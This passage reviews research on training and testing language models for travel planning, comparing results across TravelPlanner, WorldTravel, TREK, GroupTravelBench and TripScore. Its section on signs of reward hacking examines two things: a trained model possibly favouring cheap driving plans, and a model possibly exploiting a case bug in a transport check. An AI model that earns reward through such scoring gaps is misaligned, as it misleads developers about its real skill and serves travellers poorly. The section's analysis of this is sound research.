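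In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode into a series of small decisions. The model fills in one field at a time from a list of available options and can see how much money is left. The 45 human-made training plans break down into 1,395 such decisions. The researchers compared imitation with two ways of using the options the human planner didn't choose.

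In the first method, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the result of each available option before it imitates the human plans. For a trip from St. Petersburg to Rockford on $1,700, it learns that booking a $474 flight leaves $1,226. The researchers tried every available option at every decision and collected over 70,000 such examples.

In the second method, self-reflection, a model explains in writing why the human's choice was better than the alternatives, based on what each led to. The model being trained then learns to write that explanation followed by the choice.

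| Final pass rate, 180 validation requests | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |

All three models scored 0% before training. For the 3B model, self-reflection produced 58 correct plans and imitation produced 35, both using the same human examples. These scores aren't comparable with Planner-R1's, because the model didn't have to search for anything and the software kept track of its spending.

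Most of the improvement was in following the commonsense rules. Compared with imitation, self-reflection raised the share of the 3B model's plans that met all of those rules from 27.8% to 46.1%, but the share that met every hard constraint only from 46.1% to 52.2%. The explanations probably account for much of this. Zhang and colleagues had the explanations cover minimum stays, varied restaurants and the journey home as well as the budget, so besides learning from its alternatives, the model was trained on text that stated several rules that the requests leave out.

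### Combining imitation and reinforcement

Imitation can also give a weak model enough skill to benefit from a sparse reward. In March 2026, Wu and colleagues tested imitation followed by reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They generated more than 10,000 new travel requests and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt 5,000 of them with search tools. They trained the Qwen models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts, then trained them with GRPO on another 1,000 requests.

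| Final pass rate, test set, two-stage mode | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Imitation only | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Then dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Then category reward | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Then sparse reward | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Then curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

After imitation, the sparse reward no longer caused a collapse, even for a model with less than a fifth as many parameters as the one that failed in every Planner-R1 run. The model's pass rate was already 6.9%, so by a rough calculation, about 44% of groups of eight attempts would include at least one perfect plan if every request were equally difficult. The trouble with the sparse reward is therefore mainly that a model may produce too few perfect plans early in training to learn from, and good examples can solve this as well as partial credit can.

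Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need a curriculum and larger ones do best with a dense reward. Their table only weakly supports this. Scores for the best and worst rewards differ by three to six points, and the paper reports one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. Planner-R1's 32B results had margins of error of seven to 14 points over five runs. The gains from switching from imitation to reinforcement learning are much safer to rely on because they are far larger, at 23 to 43 points.

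The mix of training requests mattered more than the reward. The 3B model scored 49.9% after training on a mixture of difficulties but only 25.9% after training on hard requests alone. Its plans still met every hard constraint about as often (47.2% compared with 51.0%), but the share that met all the commonsense rules dropped from 83.0% to 48.4%. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model rarely producing successful plans for hard requests, which left it with too little reward to learn even the basics.

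### HiMAP-Travel's coordinator and day planners

In HiMAP-Travel, Bui and colleagues trained a single Qwen3-8B model to act as either a coordinator or a day planner, depending on its prompt. The coordinator assigns each day a city, a role such as departure or full stay, and a suggested share of the budget. Other copies of the model then plan the days, up to three at a time, without seeing one another's reasoning.

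When separate planners handle each day in parallel, two of them could each spend the last $200. To prevent this, the system's blocking program keeps a shared record of the money spent, the places booked and the type of transport, and checks every booking against it.

In the $600 example, suppose one day planner has booked the flight and meals take $130. Another day planner then tries to book hotel B, which would bring the total to $670. The program rejects the booking, and the second planner can report that its task is infeasible, with a shortfall of $70. That report triggers backtracking, in which the system cancels the round's bookings and the coordinator hands out a revised plan.

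HiMAP-Travel scored 52.65% on the test set, 8.67 points higher than DeepTravel, an earlier day-by-day planner trained by reinforcement learning. HiMAP-Travel's booking program also runs during the test, so its score reflects the program's help as well as what the model learned. Planner-R1's 8B version started from the same Qwen3-8B and scored 56.4% without such a program. A single well-trained planner can evidently do at least as well as HiMAP-Travel, but the two teams trained their models differently, so this doesn't show that the coordinator is useless.

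### General skill or this benchmark's rules

A model that scores 56% after training may have become better at keeping constraints, or it may have learned what this program rewards. The models never see the commonsense rules during Planner-R1's training, but they gradually learn them from the reward. A plan that repeats a restaurant scores lower, so after enough attempts the model stops repeating restaurants.

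Zhu and colleagues tested their models on three other benchmarks without further training. NATURAL PLAN covers trips, meetings and calendars, with all the information in the prompt. Multi-IF tests whether a model follows instructions that accumulate over a conversation. τ-bench consists of customer service tasks that involve tools and a shop's written policies.

| Score (%) | 8B, untrained | 8B, 2,000 steps | 8B, 3,000 steps | 32B, untrained | 32B, 2,000 steps |
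|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | 12.9 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 19.5 |
| NATURAL PLAN, meetings | 82.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| NATURAL PLAN, calendars | 22.7 | 23.2 | 20.1 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 75.4 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| τ-bench, retail | 9.5 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 28.0 | 33.9 |

The training did little harm, which is Zhu and colleagues' main claim, but most of the gains are small. Trip planning on NATURAL PLAN is the task most similar to TravelPlanner, and its prompts state the constraints, so a model that had become better at following constraints in general should score higher on it. The 8B model gained about one point after 2,000 steps, then fell below its starting score after 3,000. The 32B model gained eight points, which is the best evidence in the table that some of the skill transfers. Both models also improved on τ-bench, perhaps because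 they got better at using tools.

The contrast with TravelPlanner is partly due to the starting point. The untrained 8B model delivered no plans on TravelPlanner, so some of its rise to 56.4% came from learning to finish the task in the right format. Training can't produce that improvement on a benchmark the model could already finish.

Wu and colleagues also got mixed results on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answer with a search tool. The 7B model averaged 18.1% before training and 41.9% after imitating travel plans. Reinforcement learning with the dense reward, which produced the model's best travel score, lowered the average to 36.7%, while the category reward raised it slightly to 42.9%. They attribute the drop to overly dense rewards, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse reward also lowered the average, to 38.7%.

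One TravelPlanner result suggests that a model can learn a broader skill than meeting the constraints it practises on. When the 3B model practised only on easy requests, whose sole requirement is usually a budget, the share of its test plans that met every hard constraint rose from 20.0% to 46.9%. Practice on hard requests gave almost the same result. However, the model had already seen varied requests in the imitation stage, and a plan probably has to be complete and free of invented places before it can score on hard constraints. Improvements in those areas would therefore raise the score even if the model had learned nothing new about room rules or cuisines.

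Changing a rule would be a more direct test. If a traveller asked to have dinner at the same restaurant every night, a model that had learned TravelPlanner's usual patterns rather than how to keep constraints would still choose new restaurants. Of the other tests, the closest to this is a variant that adds requirements during the conversation, on which HiMAP-Travel passed 44.34% of cases with two turns and 37.42% with three. But the added requirements are of familiar types, and the booking program was still enforcing some of the rules.

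### Signs of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward through a gap in the scoring without doing what the developers wanted. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of scored attempts has many chances to find such gaps, and TravelPlanner's scoring has several. Zhu and colleagues do not report checking for reward hacking, and their paper contains no clear case of it.

As training went on, the 32B model searched for flights less often and chose more ground transport. This makes sense under the benchmark's rules, since driving is cheap in the database and the checks barely account for driving time. Driving the whole way also avoids breaking the rule against combining a car with a flight. The resulting plans may be valid and cheap, so this isn't cheating, but it helps the model's score more than it helps most travellers.

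Training may also have taught Planner-R1 to exploit a bug in the transport check. The model's required output format has "self-driving" in lower case, which one published version of the check misses. If the reward program had the same bug, training would have rewarded plans that included driving even when the traveller had ruled it out. Counting the self-driving trips in the model's plans for those requests would show whether this happened.

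## Results on benchmarks with schedules and linked constraints

TravelPlanner's checks almost entirely ignore timing within a day. Several other benchmarks check clock times, opening hours or fixed appointments, so they show whether models fail in the same ways when one choice restricts the next.

### NATURAL PLAN

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, June 2024), the earliest of these benchmarks, tested five models on 3,600 tasks, with all the necessary information in the prompt. The models had to plan 1,600 trips through 3 to 10 European cities, plan 1,000 days of meeting friends around San Francisco, and fit 1,000 work meetings into people's calendars. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly.

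| Model | Trips | Meeting friends | Calendars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.1% | 47.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 45.2% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.6% | 23.9% | 34.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.8% | 39.1% | 48.9% |

No model reached 50% on any task, and GPT-4o did very poorly on trip planning. Zheng and colleagues examined ten of its failed plans and found that seven used flight connections that didn't exist and three had the wrong dates.

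In one of these trips, a traveller has 14 days for Helsinki (5 days), Barcelona (5) and Florence (6), and wants to meet a friend in Florence between days 9 and 14. The only direct flights connect Barcelona with Helsinki and with Florence, so Barcelona has to come second, and the meeting dates put Florence last. GPT-4o started in Barcelona, flew to Helsinki, and then took a flight to Florence that doesn't exist. Starting in Barcelona had already ruled out a valid plan, because the traveller couldn't reach both other cities from there without the missing flight or a second stop in Barcelona.

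The date errors may come more from miscounting days than from poor planning. The three stays above add up to 16 days, which fit into 14 only because each flight day counts towards both cities. This rule isn't in the printed prompt, so the model has to work it out from five solved examples. In one failed trip, GPT-4o put the cities in the right order but scheduled a three-day stay for days 4 to 7, as if it were counting nights, and ended an eight-day trip on day 10.

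The examples also seem to matter a lot. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 2.7% of trips when it saw one example and 34.8% when it saw five, though the one-example test used a subset of the tasks. The model probably learned the counting rule or the answer format from the four extra examples, rather than becoming that much better at planning.

Asking the models to find and fix their own mistakes lowered their scores on trip planning. In one published example, GPT-4 rejected what appears to be the correct Helsinki plan because it added up the stays without allowing for flight days, which count toward the stays in both cities.

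Exact matching can be unfair too. In the printed meeting example, a visitor can meet at most two of three friends. Two different pairs are possible, but the reference includes only one, so a strict comparison would wrongly reject an equally good schedule. The trip and calendar tasks avoid this problem because Zheng and colleagues added constraints until only one solution was left.

Scores fell steeply as the tasks grew. Every model solved fewer than 5% of trips with ten cities and scored below 10% when there were more than eight friends to meet. Going from three cities to ten raises the number of possible orders from 6 to more than 3.6 million, so a model that guesses an order and doesn't revise it has almost no chance of being right. Scores fell less on calendar tasks, where extra people only add busy periods to check.

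These scores are out of date. In the 2025 Planner-R1 tests, the small Qwen3-8B solved most of the meeting-planning tasks before it was trained on travel planning. Gemini 1.5 Flash did far better on trip planning when a program could pick out a correct plan. Neither result shows how a current frontier model would do on its own.

### WorldTravel

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, released a harder test of timing in February 2026. It has 150 sightseeing tasks, 30 each in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The model uses tools to look up tickets, restaurant tables, hotels, visitor guides and travel times. A plan is feasible if it meets four kinds of time constraint:

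- An activity that needs a reservation starts at a slot that is still available.
- Each visit falls within opening hours.
- Each visit lasts long enough for the traveller, such as three hours for a thorough museum visit with children.
- The traveller has time to get from each activity to the next.

The last constraint has a formula:

sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

Here fᵢ is when activity *i* finishes, τᵢⱼ is the travel time to activity *j*, δⱼ is the time needed for queues or security checks, and sⱼ is when activity *j* starts.

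A hypothetical example shows how one late start can affect the rest of a day's schedule. A traveller can enter a museum at 10:00 or 11:00 and has a train at 16:20.

| Activity | Available starts | If the museum is at 10:00 | If the museum is at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, 2 hours | 10:00, 11:00 | 10:00–12:00 | 11:00–13:00 |
| Lunch, 75 minutes, 20 minutes away | 12:30, 13:30 | 12:30–13:45 | 13:30–14:45 |
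| Palace tour, 1 hour, 25 minutes away, arrive 15 minutes early | 14:30, 16:00 | 14:30–15:30 | 16:00–17:00 |
| Train, 30 minutes away | 16:20 | Reaches the station at 16:00 | Reaches the station at 17:30 |

An hour's delay in the morning makes the traveller miss the train by 70 minutes. Nothing looks wrong at the museum or at lunch, and the tour has a later slot, so the problem caused by the first choice appears only at the end of the day.

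Planners can make up for overspending more easily than for running late. A planner that overspends on the flight can save money on any hotel or meal, but saving time at dinner can't help the traveller reach a tour scheduled earlier that day.

Wang and colleagues made their tasks tight by starting from a working itinerary, then blocking time slots and reducing the number of tickets, often until only one valid itinerary remained. Each task has 10 to 23 constraints, with an average of more than 15. Only 6 to 13 of them concern time, and the rest, which concern exact prices and the choice of hotel, don't affect feasibility.

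The models took two versions of the test, one in which the tools returned text and one in which they returned pictures of web pages. In the pictures, the model had to notice, for example, that a greyed-out slot was unavailable. The table shows the share of feasible plans for five of the ten models.

| Model | Text | Web-page images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.67% | 19.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.33% | 14.00% |
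| GPT-5.1 | 16.67% | 2.67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.67% | 8.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.00% | – |

On a sample of 30 tasks, people produced feasible plans 77.86% of the time, so the tasks are hard but far from impossible. Reading the pages is a separate difficulty, since GPT-5.1's success rate fell by more than half when it had to work from images.

#### Fixed appointments

Timed entry is the main failure. On average, models met all the constraints on slots and opening hours in only 27% of text tasks, compared with 42% for length of visit and 40% for travel and arrival times. The counts for two OpenAI models show what the newer one had learned, out of 150 text tasks:

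| Constraints met throughout the plan | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slots and opening hours | 53 | 51 |
| Length of visit | 58 | 75 |
| Travel and arrival times | 57 | 113 |
| All of them (feasible) | 25 | 49 |

GPT-5.2 produced nearly twice as many feasible plans because it more often allowed enough time for visits and travel, but it was no better at meeting appointments. Of its 51 plans that got the slots and opening hours right, 49 were feasible, so almost all its remaining failures involved appointments.

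The slots were in the search results, so a model could fail by not looking them up, by misreading them, or by not fitting them together. To separate these causes, Wang and colleagues took the 30 tasks with the most fixed appointments (five each) and put every slot, opening time, visit length and travel time in the prompt. GPT-5.2 produced 11 feasible plans (36.67%), the same number as when it had to search. Across the five models tested, the average share of feasible plans went from 18.0% with search to 17.3% with the information in the prompt. Missing information therefore explains very little of the failure in the text version.

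These results are better evidence of trouble with joint planning than TravelPlanner's scores are. The model failed on 19 of the 30 tightest tasks even though it had the exact times, and guessing an unwritten rule about restaurants would not have helped. Prices and hotels weren't a distraction either, since GPT-5.2 produced only one more feasible plan across all 150 tasks when told to ignore them and plan only around timing.

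#### More than ten constraints

Feasibility also fell as the number of time constraints rose. Averaged over the models in the text version, it was 36.3% with 6 or 7 constraints, 18.3% with 8 or 9, 3.4% with 10 or 11, and 3.1% with 12 or more. The decline came latest for GPT-5.2, which stayed above 40% with up to nine constraints and then dropped to 13.5% with 10 or 11, a rate consistent with five successes in 37 tasks.

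As with TravelPlanner's macro pass rates, success rates inevitably drop somewhat as constraints are added. If models met each constraint independently and equally often, a 36.3% success rate on tasks with 6 or 7 constraints would mean they met each one about 86% of the time, and they would succeed on about 19% of tasks with 10 or 11. The actual rate is 3.4%, so the tasks with more constraints must also be harder in some other way.

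Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a limit on how many constraints a model can handle. That may be right, but they made many of the tasks by varying a smaller set of core scenarios, for example by changing the size or ages of the party. The tasks with ten or more constraints could come from a few unusually difficult scenarios, and the apparent threshold would then be due more to those scenarios than to the models.

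GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the 30 tasks with five appointments than on the benchmark as a whole, and the five models' average was about the same on both, although one would expect these tasks to be among the hardest. They may have fewer constraints of other kinds. A fixed appointment also removes a decision, since the planner doesn't have to choose a time for a tour with only one free slot. Adding constraints to the same itinerary one at a time would show more clearly what makes a schedule difficult.

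### TREK

*TREK*, from the summer of 2026, has 800 tasks based on an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. Of these, 533 have a solution and 267 are impossible. *TREK* tested 15 models, allowing each up to 15 tool calls per task.

A program scores each plan on up to nine points, including real bookings, budget, opening hours and whether the traveller can get from one place to the next in time. A plan succeeds only if it gets full marks on every point that applies. Each solvable task has a reference plan that gets full marks, and a panel of 15 reviewed those plans for realism. Every failure was therefore avoidable, though a person might not succeed at the first attempt.

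GPT-5.6 did best, with fully correct plans for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The runner-up, Kimi-K2.5, reached 17.1%, and the median was 6.6%.

GPT-5.6, the best model, failed to meet travellers' unstated needs in 53.7% of cases, compared with 13.3% for the timing check on same-day travel. A request might mention children or a disabled traveller without listing the facilities they need. The scoring program has a fixed list for each type of traveller and checks whether the bookings include something from it. A sensible planner could guess many of these needs, but a plan can also fail because the researchers' list differs from what a particular family would want.

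GPT-5's results on TravelPlanner had the same shape.

Weaker models struggled seriously with timing, failing on same-day travel at rates of up to 93.8%. They had a free tool that gives the same travel times the scoring program uses. Such a tool makes each journey easy to check, but the model still has to use it and rearrange the day when a journey doesn't fit.

Impossible requests were much easier, evidently because the model has to find only one reason why a trip can't work, rather than get every part of it right. GPT-5.6 recognised 97.0% of them and named the right cause: a missing flight route, a nonexistent hotel or other item, or too small a budget.

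The researchers found no benefit from reasoning in the one pair of models they could compare. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 6.6%, and Kimi-K2.5 scored 17.1%. They acknowledge that the gap may have nothing to do with reasoning, because the two models are different versions of Kimi.

### DeepPlanning and GroupTravelBench

DeepPlanning, released in January 2026, is the benchmark used in the PIVOT experiments on self-checking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best travel score there without the evaluator's help (89.3). That score isn't the percentage of correct plans, so it can't be compared with the other results here.

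The lowest scores are on *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026), a set of 650 trips in China for groups of two to six people. The model talks to simulated travellers in a group chat to learn their preferences and settle disagreements, then submits a single plan. The plan is valid if it passes nine checks, including checks on transport between cities, hotels, opening hours, overlapping activities, local transport and recorded costs. A separate score measures whether the group would like the plan.

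Qwen3.5-Plus produced the highest share of valid plans, at 12.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was far better at learning what people wanted, but 8.0% of its plans were valid. For GPT-5.1, the share was 1.0%.

The most common error by far was a missing journey within a city, such as the metro ride from a museum to lunch. Cheng and colleagues analysed four models and counted 25,000 to 74,000 missing journeys per model. The next most common error, a journey that starts from the wrong place, occurred 6,000 to 33,000 times. Timing errors, such as overlaps and visits outside opening hours, were 5 to 50 times rarer.

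DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out 42,000 journeys across 1,950 runs, or about 22 per run, so it must have omitted local journeys almost routinely. A traveller could usually fill such a gap by looking at a map, so the validity score of 8.0% probably understates how usable its plans were.

The counts also don't prove Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that timing is easy for these models. Almost every pair of neighbouring activities needs a journey, so one plan can be missing dozens of them, but a single overlap is enough to make a plan invalid. It would be more useful to know how many plans would pass if the local journeys were filled in automatically.

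### TripScore

Scores are much higher on *TripScore*, a benchmark built from requests to a working travel service. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests to a Trip.com planning tool. In 39.3% of them, users gave only the destinations and the length of the trip, and in another 38.3% they described what they wanted in their own words. Users ticked specific preferences, the kind most benchmarks rely on, in only 22.4% of requests.

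The test set has 1,000 requests of the first kind and 219 of the second. The researchers added preferences, such as a relaxed pace, to the first kind. The model receives the available flights, hotels and attractions, so it only has to plan. A feasible plan must pass a format stage, which also checks for invented or altered details, and then a commonsense stage, which checks completeness, the order of events, opening hours and being in the right city.

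In results that Qu and colleagues added in a later version, GPT-5.4 with a direct prompt passed the format stage on 82.18% of the simple requests and 89.35% of the free-form ones. These aren't feasibility rates, because some of those plans then failed on commonsense. Multiplying the two pass rates gives the share that passed both:

| GPT-5.4, direct prompt | Passed format | Of those, passed commonsense | Passed both |
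|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 82.18% | 92.02% | 75.6% |
| Free-form requests | 89.35% | 78.76% | 70.4% |

Plans for about a quarter of the simple requests and 30% of the free-form ones therefore still broke a basic rule. Up to three rounds of LLM-Modulo, with the benchmark's own rules as critics, raised the combined rates to about 85% and 82%. The average time per plan also rose, from under 30 seconds to more than 100 seconds.

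Solver-style systems did badly on free-form requests. With GPT-5.4 as the translator, the planner from ChinaTravel passed the format stage on 1.82% of them, and TTG passed it on 12.78%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the systems turning vague wishes into strict constraints, which leaves too few possible plans or none. A language model can treat "somewhere fun for the kids" as a preference and still produce a plan.

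On 50 simple requests, Claude Opus 4.6 produced feasible plans for about 45 when it answered directly, but for about 31 when it worked through Claude Code, where it could write code. It wrote useful code in only seven of the 50 runs. Both methods received the same requests, though these seem to have been easier than the full test, where the model's combined rate was about 72%.

*TripScore* also tests the effect of reasoning more directly than the Kimi comparison does. It ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off, then with it on and a request to think step by step. With reasoning, the combined pass rate on simple requests fell from about 26% to 21% for the smaller model and from 35% to 26% for the larger one. It also fell on free-form requests. These small models often failed at the format stage, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 or its rivals, but it shows that longer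 reasoning doesn't always help.

Users didn't always want plans that followed the rules. Trip.com trained Qwen3-14B on the rule-based part of the score and compared it with the commercial model it had been using. Users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's plans, more than double the commercial model's 7.35%, but they still didn't accept most of them.

### Why the scores differ so much

The models differ from one benchmark to the next, and so do the dates, but that isn't the main reason for the spread. The same models score very differently depending on the test:

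| Share of successful plans | *WorldTravel*, text | *TREK* | *GroupTravelBench* | *TripScore*, simple / free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14.0% | 4.9% | – | 71.0% / 59.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | – | 17.1% | – | 72.2% / 53.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.7% | – | 1.0% | – |

Differences in scoring explain much of the gap between the strongest models' results on *TripScore* and *TREK*. In TripScore, a plan can be feasible even if it ignores the user's budget and preferences, which affect only a separate quality score. In TREK, a plan fails if it ignores either one. If TREK required only real bookings, suitable opening hours and manageable journeys, GPT-5.6 would succeed on 81% to 86% of tasks instead of 46.2%. That would put it slightly above GPT-5.4's results on TripScore.

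The same adjustment barely helps DeepSeek-V3.2. It met TREK's requirements on opening hours and journeys in only 14.1% of tasks, so its score couldn't rise above that. On TripScore's simple requests, it scored about 71%. Both benchmarks check opening hours, but TripScore provides all the information the model needs, while TREK requires the model to search for it and also tests whether each journey fits the time available. The weaker model's higher score on TripScore seems to depend on the easier setting as well as the more lenient scoring.

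Constraint totals are hard to compare across benchmarks because researchers count them differently. Wang and colleagues count about three constraints per task in TravelPlanner and more than 15 in their own benchmark. Their TravelPlanner figure appears to include only the traveller's requests. TravelPlanner's scoring program runs between 9 and 12 checks on each plan, about as many as the 6 to 13 time constraints that determine feasibility in WorldTravel. GroupTravelBench has nine checks, but one applies to every local journey in the trip.

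The benchmarks differ more in how many acceptable plans they leave. A TravelPlanner request may allow many combinations of restaurants and hotels, and a wrong choice often affects only one check. NATURAL PLAN's trips have exactly one answer, and WorldTravel's tightest tasks were built to have one. In these tasks, a model can't fix a nearly correct plan by changing one detail, because moving one appointment may mean rebuilding the day.

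Telling GPT-5.6 more about travellers' needs could fix many of its failures on TREK, just as knowing the unwritten rules helps on TravelPlanner. In WorldTravel, GPT-5.2 already had all the times it needed and did no better, so it would need a better way to search possible schedules, or a program to do the search.
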